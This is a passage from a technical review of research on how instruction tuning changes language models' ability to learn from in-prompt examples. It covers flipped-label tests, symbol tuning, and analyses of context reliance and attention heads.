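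Llama 3.1 shows the reverse. Tuning hardly changed its state tracking but lowered its pattern-learning scores, most of all on the longest inputs. At 64,000 tokens, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model was about half a standard deviation worse than its base model at pattern learning, even though it scored higher on tests of recalling facts from the prompt (97% versus 89%). Trouble finding information in the prompt therefore can't fully explain the drop.

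The reasoning models have by far the largest losses. On pattern learning alone, Qwen3.5-9B scored more than two standard deviations below its base model, a much larger gap than the combined figure.

### Scores worse than guessing

As with Flan-PaLM's near-zero scores, Qwen3.5-9B's results are easier to interpret when compared with how a model would score if it learned nothing. For each pattern-learning task, Yen and colleagues provide a simple strategy that ignores most of the prompt, such as choosing a random legal chess move or giving every rock-paper-scissors move a probability of one third. These strategies averaged between −0.04 and 0.13 on the standardized scale, while Qwen3.5-9B scored lower, between −1.39 and −2.20.

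The published averages also make it possible to work out the lowest possible score. If $\mu_i$ is the mean score on task $i$ and $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation, a model that scored zero on every task would have a standardized average of

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{0-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} \approx -2.5.$$

Qwen3.5-9B scored −2.20, close to that floor. It still answered 92% of the recall questions correctly at the same input length, so it could read the prompt and usually reply. Weak learning alone would have left its score near those of the simple strategies. A more likely explanation is that it often failed to produce an answer. Scores on the forecasting and market tasks vary so little between models that even a moderate number of missing answers has a large effect on the standardized average.

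Yen and colleagues observed this kind of failure directly. They gave reasoning models about 16,000 extra tokens for thinking and told them to finish within that limit, but on some tasks many models, especially the Qwen models, ran out before giving a final answer. In one cup-swapping problem, a Qwen model was listing moves one by one and had reached number 817 when it ran out of tokens.

Raising the token budget from 8,000 to 16,000 sometimes improved the scores. Raising it to 32,000 helped little further and sometimes lowered them. This weakens the case that a slightly larger budget would fix everything, but it doesn't show that the models finished their reasoning, because a model that tries to write out thousands of steps can use up 32,000 tokens too.

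Other models finished but settled on a pattern too quickly. In a market task, the answer matched the last number in the data in two examples. The reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B took this for the rule, ignored the rest of the prompt and chose the wrong answer. This is poor learning in a practical sense, since the prompt contained plenty of evidence against the rule. But it differs from an inability to learn from examples, because the model readily inferred a rule from them. LEAPS includes no base version of GPT-OSS-120B, so it can't show whether post-training caused this behavior.

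Two later versions of Qwen3-30B, one that reasons before answering and one that answers directly, help separate the effect of reasoning from that of post-training in general. On pattern learning, the direct version did better at five of the six input lengths. Up to 32,000 tokens, it also roughly matched or beat the original Qwen3-30B base model. Both versions were post-trained, so the reasoning version's weaker results probably come more from its reasoning than from any general damage from tuning.

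Overconfidence, as well as missing answers, can push a model's score below those of the simple strategies. Rock-paper-scissors and forecasting both require probabilities, and a badly overconfident model can score worse on them than one whose probabilities reflect its uncertainty. This might explain part of the Llama losses, since those models don't use their budget on reasoning.

### How widespread is the loss?

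Extensively post-trained models can still be very good at learning patterns from a prompt. From 16,000 tokens upward, all five commercial models that Yen and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, beat every open-weight model on these tasks, base or tuned. Without access to the commercial base models, nobody outside the companies can say whether those would have done better still. Gao and Gao's measurements on Qwen3-4B also suggest that post-training preserves this ability, since the demonstrations had a larger effect on the post-trained model's answers than on the base model's.

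A partial loss in some models is more plausible. Gemma-4-31B is perhaps the best example. At 8,000 tokens, the base model scored 0.83, the tuned model 0.42 and the simple strategies 0.13. The tuned model therefore did better than a model that had learned nothing, but worse than its base. By 64,000 tokens it had overtaken the base model. One would expect both results if the tuned model learned more slowly and needed more examples to reach the same point. However, the comparison isn't clean, because the tuned model received its prompt in a chat template and the base model received plain text.

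A loss of learning ability remains a poor explanation for Flan-PaLM's resistance to flipped labels. The lost ability on SUBJ may contribute to the resistance on that dataset, but it can't explain why every Flan-PaLM model resisted flipped labels on all five.

Llama-3.1-8B is harder to judge. Its Instruct version followed flipped labels less often than the base model in most of Krishna Kumar's two-class tests, and LEAPS shows that it is also worse at learning patterns unrelated to flipped labels. Reduced learning ability could therefore explain part of the difference in following flipped labels. But the Instruct version's LEAPS scores are below those of the simple strategies even at 8,000 tokens, so unusable or overconfident answers may account for some of its gap with the base model on LEAPS. Giving both versions short foo/bar prompts and comparing only the probabilities of "foo" and "bar"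 would take little compute and would help show whether the Instruct version is worse at learning.

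## Telling the model in words that the labels are reversed

A tuned model might learn the reversed rule from its examples and still not use it. If a user pastes in thirty reviews with all the praise marked "negative", the most likely cause in everyday work is a mistake, such as a swapped spreadsheet column, and the user probably wants the next review labeled correctly. The benign-prompt explanation is that post-training has taught the model to respond as if requests are sincere and examples are meant to be correct, so it gives the answer the user seems to want. If so, a sentence saying that the reversal is deliberate should remove most of the resistance, as the Bayesian model predicted. It should remove less if the problem is that the labels' ordinary meanings are hard to override.

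### Why more examples might not help

In its strongest form, the explanation allows the model to recognise that every label is reversed. Suppose there are two possible causes of a set of flipped demonstrations $D$. Either the user reversed the labels deliberately, or an accident swapped them all. Both causes predict exactly the same demonstrations, so Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{deliberate} \mid D)}{P(\text{accident} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{deliberate})}{P(\text{accident})}.$$

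If accidental reversals are nine times as common as deliberate ones, a model that aims to give the answer the user wants would assign the flipped label a probability of about 10%, whether the prompt contained eight demonstrations or eight hundred. By contrast, the errors assumed in the Bayesian model were independent of one another, so enough demonstrations could outweigh them.

This also explains why tuning would matter. A base model predicts how a document continues, and a document with swapped labels will continue with swapped labels whether the swap was deliberate or a mistake. The difference matters only for a model trained to give useful answers. Such a model could resist flipped labels even if tuning hadn't changed its priors about the word "positive". It would still learn arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", because nobody labels a review "foo" by accident.

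Two earlier results count against this strong form. Text-davinci-002 mostly followed flipped demonstrations, even though the answers used to tune it should have encouraged it to expect sincere prompts. In Bigelow and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adopted rotated labels once the prompt was long enough. These results are still consistent with a weaker form, in which the expectation only makes the model slower to adopt the changed labels.

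No published study seems to have compared base and tuned models on flipped demonstrations with and without an announcement that the labels are reversed, which is the comparison needed to test the explanation. The closest proposal about training data comes from *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several Chinese universities. It argues that people who write training answers follow an "idealized paradigm" of correct, well-formatted responses, and that models then struggle with requests that break those conventions. A clear request should correct a wrong guess about what the user wants, but the paper describes something more like a habit, which could persist even when the request is clear.

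The benchmark's scores look more like habit. On English prompts that explicitly asked for incorrect answers, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 14% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero, but OpenAI's o3-mini scored 94%. Training models to be truthful could also produce low scores, and the benchmark included no base models, so it can't show that tuning was the cause.

### Vouching for the examples without stating the rule

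Telling a model that "positive means negative" is an imperfect test, because tuned models are better at following instructions in general. The model could even ignore the demonstrations and reverse its usual answers.

A better sentence would confirm that the labels are intentional without revealing the rule, for instance "Every label below is exactly as intended." Without the examples, this sentence gives no information about which label to choose, so any improvement has to come from how the model uses them. If the benign-prompt explanation is right, the sentence should help a tuned model a lot with flipped labels and hardly at all with "foo" and "bar". If the tuned model instead has stronger priors about the label words, the sentence should help little with either.

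### Three prompts for base models

Kossen and colleagues tried announcements in an appendix to their flipped-label study. They put one of three sentences before the demonstrations:

- The "instruct" prompt stated that negative means positive and positive means negative.
- The "ignore" prompt told the model to ignore all prior knowledge.
- The "invert" prompt told it to flip the meaning for all answers.

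The prompts worked best for LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B on film reviews. Performance on flipped labels improved at first, mainly with the "instruct" and "invert" prompts, but then sometimes dipped. With many demonstrations, none of the prompts was better than no prompt, and performance levelled off lower than with ordinary labels. For LLaMA-2-70B, the effect was surprisingly weak throughout.

The two prompts that state the reversal helped most, so much of the early gain may have come from following a stated rule rather than trusting the examples more. The later convergence is harder to explain. If announcing the reversal added a constant amount to the log-odds, the effect should still have been visible in long prompts, because the models were not yet fully confident in the flipped labels. The announcement's influence probably faded as more demonstrations separated it from the test item. Kossen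 and colleagues suggest that the dip could mean the model was forgetting the prompt. The "invert" prompt is also ambiguous, because a model that had learned the reversed rule from the examples and then inverted its answer as instructed would return to the ordinary label.

These three models are all base models, and the appendix doesn't discuss any difference between Falcon and Falcon-Instruct. The appendix therefore shows that simply telling a base model the labels are flipped doesn't remove its difficulty with them, but leaves open whether this would remove the extra resistance that comes with tuning.

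### Instructions to use the wrong word

In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested tuned models on label rules stated in the prompt. A verbalizer is the mapping from a class to the word the model should output. A typical prompt specified which word to output for a positive film review and which for a negative one. For a positive review, the word could be natural ("positive"), neutral ("foo") or unnatural ("negative"). The main experiments used no demonstrations and covered nine two-class datasets with 100 examples for each mapping.

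The models included OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and three open families with up to 30 billion parameters: Flan-T5, Vicuna and OPT-IML. The strongest OpenAI models did almost as well with neutral words as with natural ones. But even GPT-4 and ChatGPT averaged close to 50% when the label names were swapped.

That average combines two opposite results. On the film reviews of SST-2, GPT-4 lost only 5 points when the names were swapped, and ChatGPT gained 1. On SICK, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, GPT-4 lost 99 points and ChatGPT lost 96, so they must have scored at most 1% and 4% with the swapped names. Scores that low mean the models gave the ordinary label almost every time, since confused models would have scored near 50%.

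Li and colleagues suggest that sentiment takes less reasoning than entailment, making it easier for the model to apply an odd rule as well. Adding "Let's think step by step" helped greatly on the entailment datasets and little on sentiment, which supports this explanation. It also lifted both models' averages above chance, but GPT-4 was still 24 points below its score with natural labels and ChatGPT 17 points below its own.

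Wei and colleagues found that Flan-PaLM resisted flipped demonstrations. Li and colleagues reply that tuned models can flip labels on some tasks when the instructions say so, which is true of the OpenAI models. But the largest Flan-T5 model, a smaller relative of Flan-PaLM, stayed well below 50% with swapped label names, even when told to think step by step. A wrong guess about what the user wants therefore seems, on its own, a poor explanation for why models with this kind of tuning resist flipped labels.

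The instructions left some room for such a guess, because they stated the mapping without saying it was deliberate. An instruction to answer "contradiction" when one sentence follows from another looks very much like a typing error. Four demonstrations of the mapping would make a typing error a less likely explanation, and Li and colleagues tried this with newer versions of the two OpenAI models.

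| Model | Natural names, no examples | Natural names, four examples | Swapped names, no examples | Swapped names, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.8 | 85.1 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 58.4 | 88.4 |

*Average accuracy on nine datasets, in percent, scored against the mapping in the instruction.*

GPT-4 gained 30 points and nearly matched its natural-label score, so a heavily post-trained model could follow reversed labels almost perfectly when the examples and the instruction agreed. ChatGPT gained only 4 points. The examples may have given GPT-4 evidence that the mapping was intended, or they may have made an awkward instruction easier to apply.

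### Redefined words in newer chat models

Newer and larger chat models mostly obey a stated reversal. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked Qwen3.5 chat models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters to give the opposite sentiment, or to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. Their failure rate counts only items that the model gets right when asked normally. If $y$ is the true answer, $\hat{y}^{\text{s}}$ the model's answer to the standard instruction and $\hat{y}^{\text{ns}}$ its answer to the odd one, the rate is

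$$P(\hat{y}^{\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y).$$

This avoids counting a model's inability to answer correctly as compliance with the instruction. On multiple-choice questions about reading passages, the smallest model gave the correct option 96% of the time when told to give a wrong one, compared with 4% for the largest. On sentiment, the rate of correct answers also fell as model size increased. The large models presumably encode the meaning of "positive" at least as well as the small ones, so encoding it doesn't prevent them from reversing the label when instructed.

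Later text can easily undo a stated redefinition, though. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, using 870 ordered pairs of words. For example, if the model is told that "letter" means "mouse", it should complete the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray ..." with "letter". On average, such instructions raised the probability of the substituted word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%. A single later sentence that used the words the other way round reversed the effect. So did an ordinary sentence that called the animal a mouse.

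Their control condition gives some support to the benign-prompt explanation. An odd sentence such as "The letter eats crumbs" had almost no effect when no redefinition came before it, but after a redefinition, the same sentence could reverse the model's preference. This is what we would expect if the model treated odd usage as a mistake until the prompt indicated that words were being used in unusual ways. The evidence is only suggestive, because a word that has just appeared in a prompt becomes more likely to appear again, and Goworek and Dubossarsky can't rule out such effects. They also didn't test a base model.

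Some commercial models still revert to the usual meaning when a prompt redefines a symbol. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, tested three of them on logic problems with redefined operators. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.4%, which corresponds to one or two mistakes on seven questions, too small a difference to rank the models. One prompt defined $AB$, which normally means "A and B", as $A+B$, meaning "A or B", and asked the models to simplify $AB + A'B$, where $A'$ means "not A". Under the new definition, this expression is always true, but GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro used the standard rule and answered $B$.

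Another prompt described a NAND gate as giving 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate behaves. Claude rejected the description and used the standard definition. Thota and colleagues count this as ignoring the prompt's definition, but the prompt looks just like a student's mistake, and many users would have wanted the correction.

### Reasoning that treats odd conditions as typos

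A reasoning model's written thinking can sometimes include an explicit suggestion that the prompt contains an error. There seems to be no published collection of reasoning traces for flipped-label prompts. The closest evidence comes from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 simplified versions of well-known puzzles, and the models often solved the familiar version instead. In one recurring pattern, which the researchers call "input distrust", the model treats a condition in the problem as a typo, a translation mistake or some other input error and then disregards it.

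The prompt for one puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but the model treated that statement as a typo too in its reasoning. An announcement can therefore fail because the model takes it for a mistake, so a failed announcement is weaker evidence against the benign-prompt explanation than a successful one is for it.

Jang and colleagues also told Qwen3-32B that the problems contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions, which is close to vouching for the examples.

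| Qwen3-32B | Altered AIME problems | Altered MATH500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 29.6 | 30.6 |
| Reasoning on, best of three hints | 42.7 | 40.5 |
| Reasoning cut off after 2,000 tokens | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Reasoning off | 43.4 | 47.1 |

*Accuracy in percent, on problems adapted from a mathematics competition (AIME) and a mathematics benchmark (MATH500). The margins of error are 5 to 8 points.*

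The best hint recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to reasoning on the AIME problems and about 60% of it on the others. The weakest hints gained 6 points and 1 point, respectively. Distrust of the input may explain a fair part of the failures, though the sets contain only 34 and 50 problems, and a reminder to follow instructions could help for other reasons. Cutting the reasoning short did at least as well as the best hint, which suggests that the model explained away the odd conditions as it kept reasoning. However, stopping early also lowered accuracy on the original AIME problems from 73% to 29%.

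Reasoning has the opposite effect in *Inverse IFEval*. On requests for incorrect answers, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 57%, compared with 14% for the version that answers directly. The two results are compatible if reasoning helps a model carry out an explicit request but also lets it reinterpret a condition that looks wrong. Flipping the labels without telling the model is more like the altered problems, so reasoning might well make the model more resistant to following the flipped labels.

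### Obeying a rule and learning it from examples

Even if a model follows the announcement perfectly, this doesn't show whether it could have inferred the rule from the examples alone. Researchers can separate obeying from inferring by making the instruction and the examples disagree. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave 13 models an instruction, such as to answer in a particular language, followed by up to 50 assistant turns that did something else. The average rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99% across models. Some chat models therefore continue a demonstrated pattern against an explicit request, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of the ability to learn from examples. Because models vary so much, one can assume little about Krishna Kumar's comparison, where a fixed instruction contradicted the flipped demonstrations.

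A model's written reasoning does not reliably show what caused its answer either. A model might write that the labels are a mistake when it would have answered "positive" anyway. A model can also reason correctly and then give an answer that does not match its reasoning. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) has a category for cases where the model correctly works out which instructions apply but does not follow them in its final response. In *TuringSpace* (2026), which tests models on interactive puzzles, models that had reasoned out the correct solution usually did not adopt it.

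A trace or reply that doesn't mention odd labels is also weak evidence that the model failed to notice them. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that 14 open-weight models flagged or hedged a conflict between instructions in at most 2.92% of replies. But *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested conflict detection directly, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% on a measure that combines missed conflicts and false alarms. Even models that detected conflicts well rarely mentioned them to the user.

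## Fine-tuning experiments that weaken or restore the use of examples

Paired comparisons can't show which part of the tuning data made a model resist flipped labels. Researchers can get closer to a cause by designing the training data themselves and checking whether training on it makes the model rely more or less on its prompt.

### Why instruction data may teach models to neglect demonstrations

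Wei, Hou and colleagues attribute models' weak use of examples to redundancy in the training prompts. Suppose a prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative, shows four labeled reviews and ends with a fifth to classify. The instruction and the label words already define the task, so a model can answer correctly while ignoring the four examples, and training does not favor using them.

Training gives a model little incentive to use the demonstrations when the instruction and label words already make the answer clear. The loss for each item is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. If the instruction and label words alone bring that probability to 95%, the loss is 0.05 nats, and even perfect use of the demonstrations can't lower it by more than that. If the instruction is removed and the labels are changed to "foo" and "bar", a model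 that splits its probability evenly between the two labels has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Only the pairings in the demonstrations show which label goes with praise, so using them can lower the loss by more than 13 times as much as in the first case.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, instruction-tuned a model with 770 million parameters on hundreds of tasks, with one worked example in each prompt. In one version, the examples had wrong answers in the right format. On new tasks with correct examples, this version did almost as well as one trained on correct examples, as long as training used no more than 50 instances per task. With 200 per task, training on correct examples gave a slight advantage. The models had evidently learned little from how inputs were paired with answers in the worked examples.

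Wrong examples at test time still lowered the scores of every version, so the models were not ignoring the examples. Most of the tasks with large drops were analogies, where the example presumably conveys more of the rule than it does in classification.

Adding more context to the training data helps only if the context is useful. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that three instruction datasets contain few instructions whose answers depend on supplied context, and that marking these instructions with a special indicator during training improved performance on tasks that need context. *Contrast Matters* (2026) covers training on prompts that contain demonstrations, for translation and for turning questions into database queries or other formal code. Models trained with randomly selected demonstrations later gained little even from closely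 related ones. Models trained with demonstrations that closely resembled the target became more likely to copy the demonstrations' labels and did worse on inputs with no close match. Training with a mixture of both kinds of demonstrations avoided both problems.

Redundancy explains why instruction tuning might fail to improve the use of demonstrations, but not why Flan-PaLM became worse than PaLM at following flipped labels. A skill that training neither rewards nor penalizes could stay as it was, so something must also push the model towards the ordinary meaning of the labels.

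### Symbol tuning

Wei, Hou and colleagues designed a kind of fine-tuning that removes the redundancy. They call it symbol tuning, and it works as follows:

1. Take 22 public classification datasets, on tasks such as sentiment, entailment and paraphrase, with at most 25,000 examples from each.
2. Build prompts with 2 to 10 demonstrations per class, in one of ten plain formats and without any instruction.
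3. Replace the labels in each prompt with arbitrary symbols from a set of about 30,000 integers, letter combinations and unrelated words. "Positive" might become "418" throughout one prompt and "lantern" throughout the next.
4. Fine-tune Flan-PaLM on these prompts, for 4,000 steps at 8 and 62 billion parameters and 1,000 steps at 540 billion.

This tuning took at most a tenth as many steps as Flan-PaLM's instruction tuning. Tuning the smallest model for 1,000 steps took 16 minutes on 64 of Google's TPU chips. Most of the change in performance came within the first 1,000 to 2,000 steps.

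The researchers tested the models on 11 datasets that neither round of tuning had included, with four demonstrations per class. The flipped-label test used the six datasets that have two classes. Symbol tuning had included no flipped labels. As a control, they trained Flan-PaLM for the same number of extra steps on its original instruction data.

| Model | Flan-PaLM | After more instruction tuning | After symbol tuning | Gain from symbol tuning |
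|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 26.5 | 26.3 | 53.0 | 26.5 |
| 62B | 23.8 | 24.2 | 57.5 | 33.7 |
| 62B, longer pretraining | 27.3 | 26.5 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| 540B | 20.7 | 19.2 | 54.7 | 34.0 |

*Accuracy in percent with flipped labels, scored against the flipped labels. The gain is over the original Flan-PaLM, in percentage points.*

Further instruction tuning changed almost nothing, so the gains came from the new data, not the extra training steps. The symbol-tuned models also matched or beat the original PaLM models on this test.

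Wei, Hou and colleagues write that the symbol-tuned models were, on average, not significantly better than guessing, which may slightly understate their performance. The test items alone give each average a standard error of about 2.6 points. The 8B and 540B models are within two standard errors of chance, but both 62B models are clearly above it. The models also did much better than chance on some datasets, including SUBJ, so they were near or below chance on others.

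With ordinary labels, the symbol-tuned models were roughly 71% to 86% accurate on the same six datasets. The mixture formula therefore implies that they followed the flipped demonstrations on about 56% to 67% of items, compared with 5% to 8% for the three standard Flan-PaLM models before symbol tuning.

After this fine-tuning, the smallest model (8B) did worse with ordinary labels. Its average accuracy over the 11 datasets fell by 6.3 points when the prompt had an instruction and by 7.3 when it didn't. The larger models gained 1 to 4 points. The researchers suspect that the 8B model overfitted and began to treat every label as an arbitrary symbol, even when its meaning would have helped.

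Symbol tuning also improved accuracy with arbitrary labels, by 5.5 to 11.1 points in prompts without instructions. Some of that gain may come from answer format, because Flan-PaLM apparently failed to use the permitted labels when it saw only one demonstration per class, and symbol tuning largely fixed this. Format can't explain the gain on flipped labels, since those are ordinary words that Flan-PaLM already used as answers.

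Puzzles in which the model has to infer an operation on lists of numbers, such as removing the last element, give better evidence of improved learning. The tuning data contained no such puzzles, yet accuracy rose by 18.2 points for the 8B model, 11.1 for the 62B and 3.6 for the 540B. The control is more important for these results, because extra instruction tuning alone produced about 10 of the 15.5 points gained by the 62B model with longer pretraining.

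### A weaker prior or more weight on the demonstrations?

The quick recovery is evidence against the idea that instruction tuning destroys the ability to learn from examples. If it had, the models would have had to relearn the ability, and a thousand steps seems very few for that, particularly at 540 billion parameters. But the recovery doesn't show what had suppressed the ability. In the Bayesian model, symbol tuning could have lowered $L_0$, the head start of the ordinary mapping, or raised $w$, the weight of each demonstration.

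In the same paper, Wei, Hou and colleagues also repeated symbol tuning with only one type of symbol at a time, and the results give some evidence about which it was.

| Symbols used in tuning | Flipped labels, 8B | Flipped labels, 62B | Arbitrary labels, 8B | Arbitrary labels, 62B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No symbol tuning | 26.5 | 23.8 | 44.2 | 50.5 |
| Integers | 33.3 | 30.7 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
| Letter combinations | 34.3 | 33.5 | 54.7 | 59.4 |
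| Words | 54.8 | 54.2 | 54.9 | 60.7 |

*Accuracy in percent, in prompts without instructions for the arbitrary labels.*

Tuning on letter combinations improved learning with arbitrary labels about as much as tuning on words did, but flipped-label scores were 20 points lower. Tuning on words therefore does more than give demonstrations more weight in general, since that alone should have helped about equally with flipped labels in both cases. It also pairs familiar words with unrelated classes, which could weaken the model's prior expectation that a word used as a label has its usual meaning.

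The researchers also mixed symbol-tuning data with instruction data. Performance on arbitrary labels changed considerably with only 16% symbol-tuning data in the mixture, and a higher share made little further difference. But accuracy on flipped labels kept rising as the share increased. This fits the same explanation, since every ordinary instruction example in the mixture reinforces the usual meaning of label words.

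Neither result is conclusive, because the model might have learned to give demonstrations more weight specifically when the labels are words, which would produce the same scores. The team also tuned models on prompts in which each demonstration had a randomly chosen symbol as its label, so there was no rule to learn. This breaks the link between words and meanings without rewarding use of the demonstrations, so a rise in flipped-label scores would have been strong evidence for a weaker prior. The tuning didn't improve learning with arbitrary labels, and the paper doesn't report flipped-label scores for these models.

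Quick recovery may also occur because any further training weakens the effects of earlier tuning. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that the more post-training had improved a task, the more performance on it fell after later fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9. Using extra instruction tuning as a control can't rule out this explanation, because it renews the effects of the earlier tuning. The versions of Flan-PaLM tuned on integers or letters are a better control, because they also received new data of an unfamiliar kind. Their flipped-label scores rose by only 5 to 10 points, so this general weakening could explain at most a small part of the recovery.

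### Why reliance on context can rise and then fall

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models throughout instruction tuning, not only at the end. Their experiments used facts rather than labels. A prompt might include a passage implying that the capital of France is Lyon and then ask for the capital. They measured how often the model gave the answer in the passage instead of the one it had learned in pretraining. They also used instructions that conflict with a well-known phrase, such as asking for a version of "Absence makes the heart grow..." that ends in "heavy".

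During instruction tuning, reliance on the context first rose and then fell for every combination of three base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and three common instruction datasets. For Llama-2-7B on the TULU dataset, it rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. The peak often came well before the model had seen all the training data once, and scores on standard benchmarks kept improving long afterward. Reliance fell even when prompts told the model to prioritize the context, so uncertainty about what the user wants probably doesn't explain the decline.

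The team then removed different parts of the training data to find the cause, mostly using Llama-2-7B and the Alpaca dataset:

- Removing examples that mention countries or their capitals left the decline in place on questions about capitals, so the model wasn't just memorizing facts that contradicted the test passages.
- Keeping only the examples that include some context, around 30% of the dataset, also left the decline in place.
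- Removing the quarter of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the context almost eliminated it.

The harmful examples were apparently those in which the context repeats what the model already knows, such as a question about which country Lionel Messi plays for, with an overview of his career as context. Goyal and colleagues call these examples "non-context-critical" and use "context-critical" for examples that need their context.

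Their explanation rests on how gradients change during training. They analyze a model with a single layer of attention, which divides its attention between the context and the subject of the question. In a simplified version, let $\sigma$ be the share of attention on the context, and let $v_c$ and $v_s$ be how strongly the context and the subject support the correct answer. If $p$ is the probability of that answer, one training example pushes attention towards the context by

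$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \sigma} = (1-p)(v_c - v_s).$$

The first factor gives the size, which shrinks as the model becomes more confident of the right answer. The second gives the direction, which is positive when only the context supplies the answer and negative when the model's memory of the subject predicts the answer better than the context does.

Invented numbers can illustrate the reversal. Let $v_c - v_s$ be 1 for a context-critical example and −1 for a redundant one. Early on, the model might give the correct answer a probability of 10% on the context-critical example and 70% on the redundant one, whose answer it already remembers. The pushes are then 0.9 towards the context and 0.3 away from it. Once the model has learned to read the context, the probabilities might be 95% and 80%, so the pushes become 0.05 and 0.2. The net push is now away from the context, even though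 the training data haven't changed.

Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal happens in their one-layer model under certain assumptions, including that at least half of the examples are context-critical. They also prove that adding pure recall questions, which have no context, shifts attention further towards the subject. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the context also rose and then fell, but they don't claim that this caused the change in behavior.

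The argument also applies naturally to labels, with demonstrations as the context and the usual meanings of the label words as the remembered facts. A sentiment example with ordinary labels is redundant in the harmful sense, while one with symbol labels is context-critical. This would explain the push away from demonstrations, which redundancy alone doesn't, and would make symbol tuning similar to removing the harmful examples. It also predicts that label-following should rise early in instruction tuning and fall later. Wei, Hou and colleagues tested Flan-PaLM only after its full instruction tuning, so they would have missed an early rise.

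Llama-2-7B ended at about 35% on TULU, no lower than it began, whereas Flan-PaLM ended well below PaLM. Llama's low starting point may partly reflect a base model's trouble with the instruction format. If so, the early rise overstates how much the model's reliance on context grew.

### Can other training data reverse the effect?

Training can also make a model rely on context too much. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3 models with up to eight relevant documents in each prompt. The models improved when the test documents supported the right answer, but did worse with no documents or with documents that supported a wrong answer. Whether fine-tuning makes a model favor its memory or the prompt therefore depends on which was useful during training.

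Goyal and colleagues tried adding training examples whose context contradicts known facts, which resembles training on flipped labels. With Alpaca, this improved performance on altered biographies, which closely resemble the added examples, but not on altered quotations. It also lowered accuracy on SQuAD, an ordinary reading-comprehension test, from 76% to 62%. Symbol tuning seems to generalize better, since it improved flipped-label performance without any flipped labels in training, possibly because arbitrary symbols train the model to use the prompt without training it to discount what it learned earlier.

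Another approach is to change only some of the weights. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which parts of a prompt the model attends to, and the value matrix determines what information it takes from them. Updating only the query and key matrices helped on just one of Goyal and colleagues' three tests. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) reach nearly the opposite recommendation from a theoretical analysis of simplified attention. They find that training a model to answer without examples can damage in-context learning if it changes all the attention weights, and that updating only the value matrix preserves it. Goyal and colleagues want to keep the model from storing more facts, which they associate with the value matrix, whereas Lee and colleagues want to preserve its method of reading examples.

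Lee and colleagues also analyze adding a loss for prompts with examples, which mainly improves in-context learning on the target task but worsens performance on tasks outside the training data. That may be why symbol tuning needs a variety of datasets. When Wei, Hou and colleagues used only one or two, the models got better with arbitrary labels but worse with ordinary ones.

### Are the components for using context still there?

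If tuning only suppresses a model's ability to use context, the parts of the model responsible for that ability should still be present. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, looked for these parts in the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts stated a false fact, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and then gave the start of the same sentence for the model to complete.

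| Model | One false sentence, base | One false sentence, tuned | False passage, base | False passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

*Share of prompts on which the model gave the false answer, in percent.*

The tuned models followed a single false sentence much less often than their base models, as with flipped labels. But eight or nine of the ten attention heads that most influenced the choice were the same before and after tuning. Disabling the five heads that most favored the context reduced reliance on it in both the tuned and base models, while disabling random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens or weakens the influence of existing heads rather than replacing them.

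The passages show that the tuned models could still follow false context. A longer passage looks more like evidence and less like a mistake, which would fit the benign-prompt explanation. But it also repeats the false answer three to five times, so copying may have contributed. Nobody has checked whether the same heads handle demonstrations with flipped labels. The tuned models received plain text without a chat template.

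### Symbol tuning on an open model

A search found only one replication of symbol tuning on an open model, a side experiment in a paper about compressing prompts. Phang (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of HyperTuning via Gisting*, applied symbol tuning to Llama-2-7B and used the same 11 test datasets with arbitrary labels. With 16 demonstrations, average accuracy rose from 60.3% to 63.9%. Accuracy rose on eight datasets, by up to 19 points, and fell on three, by up to 13 points.

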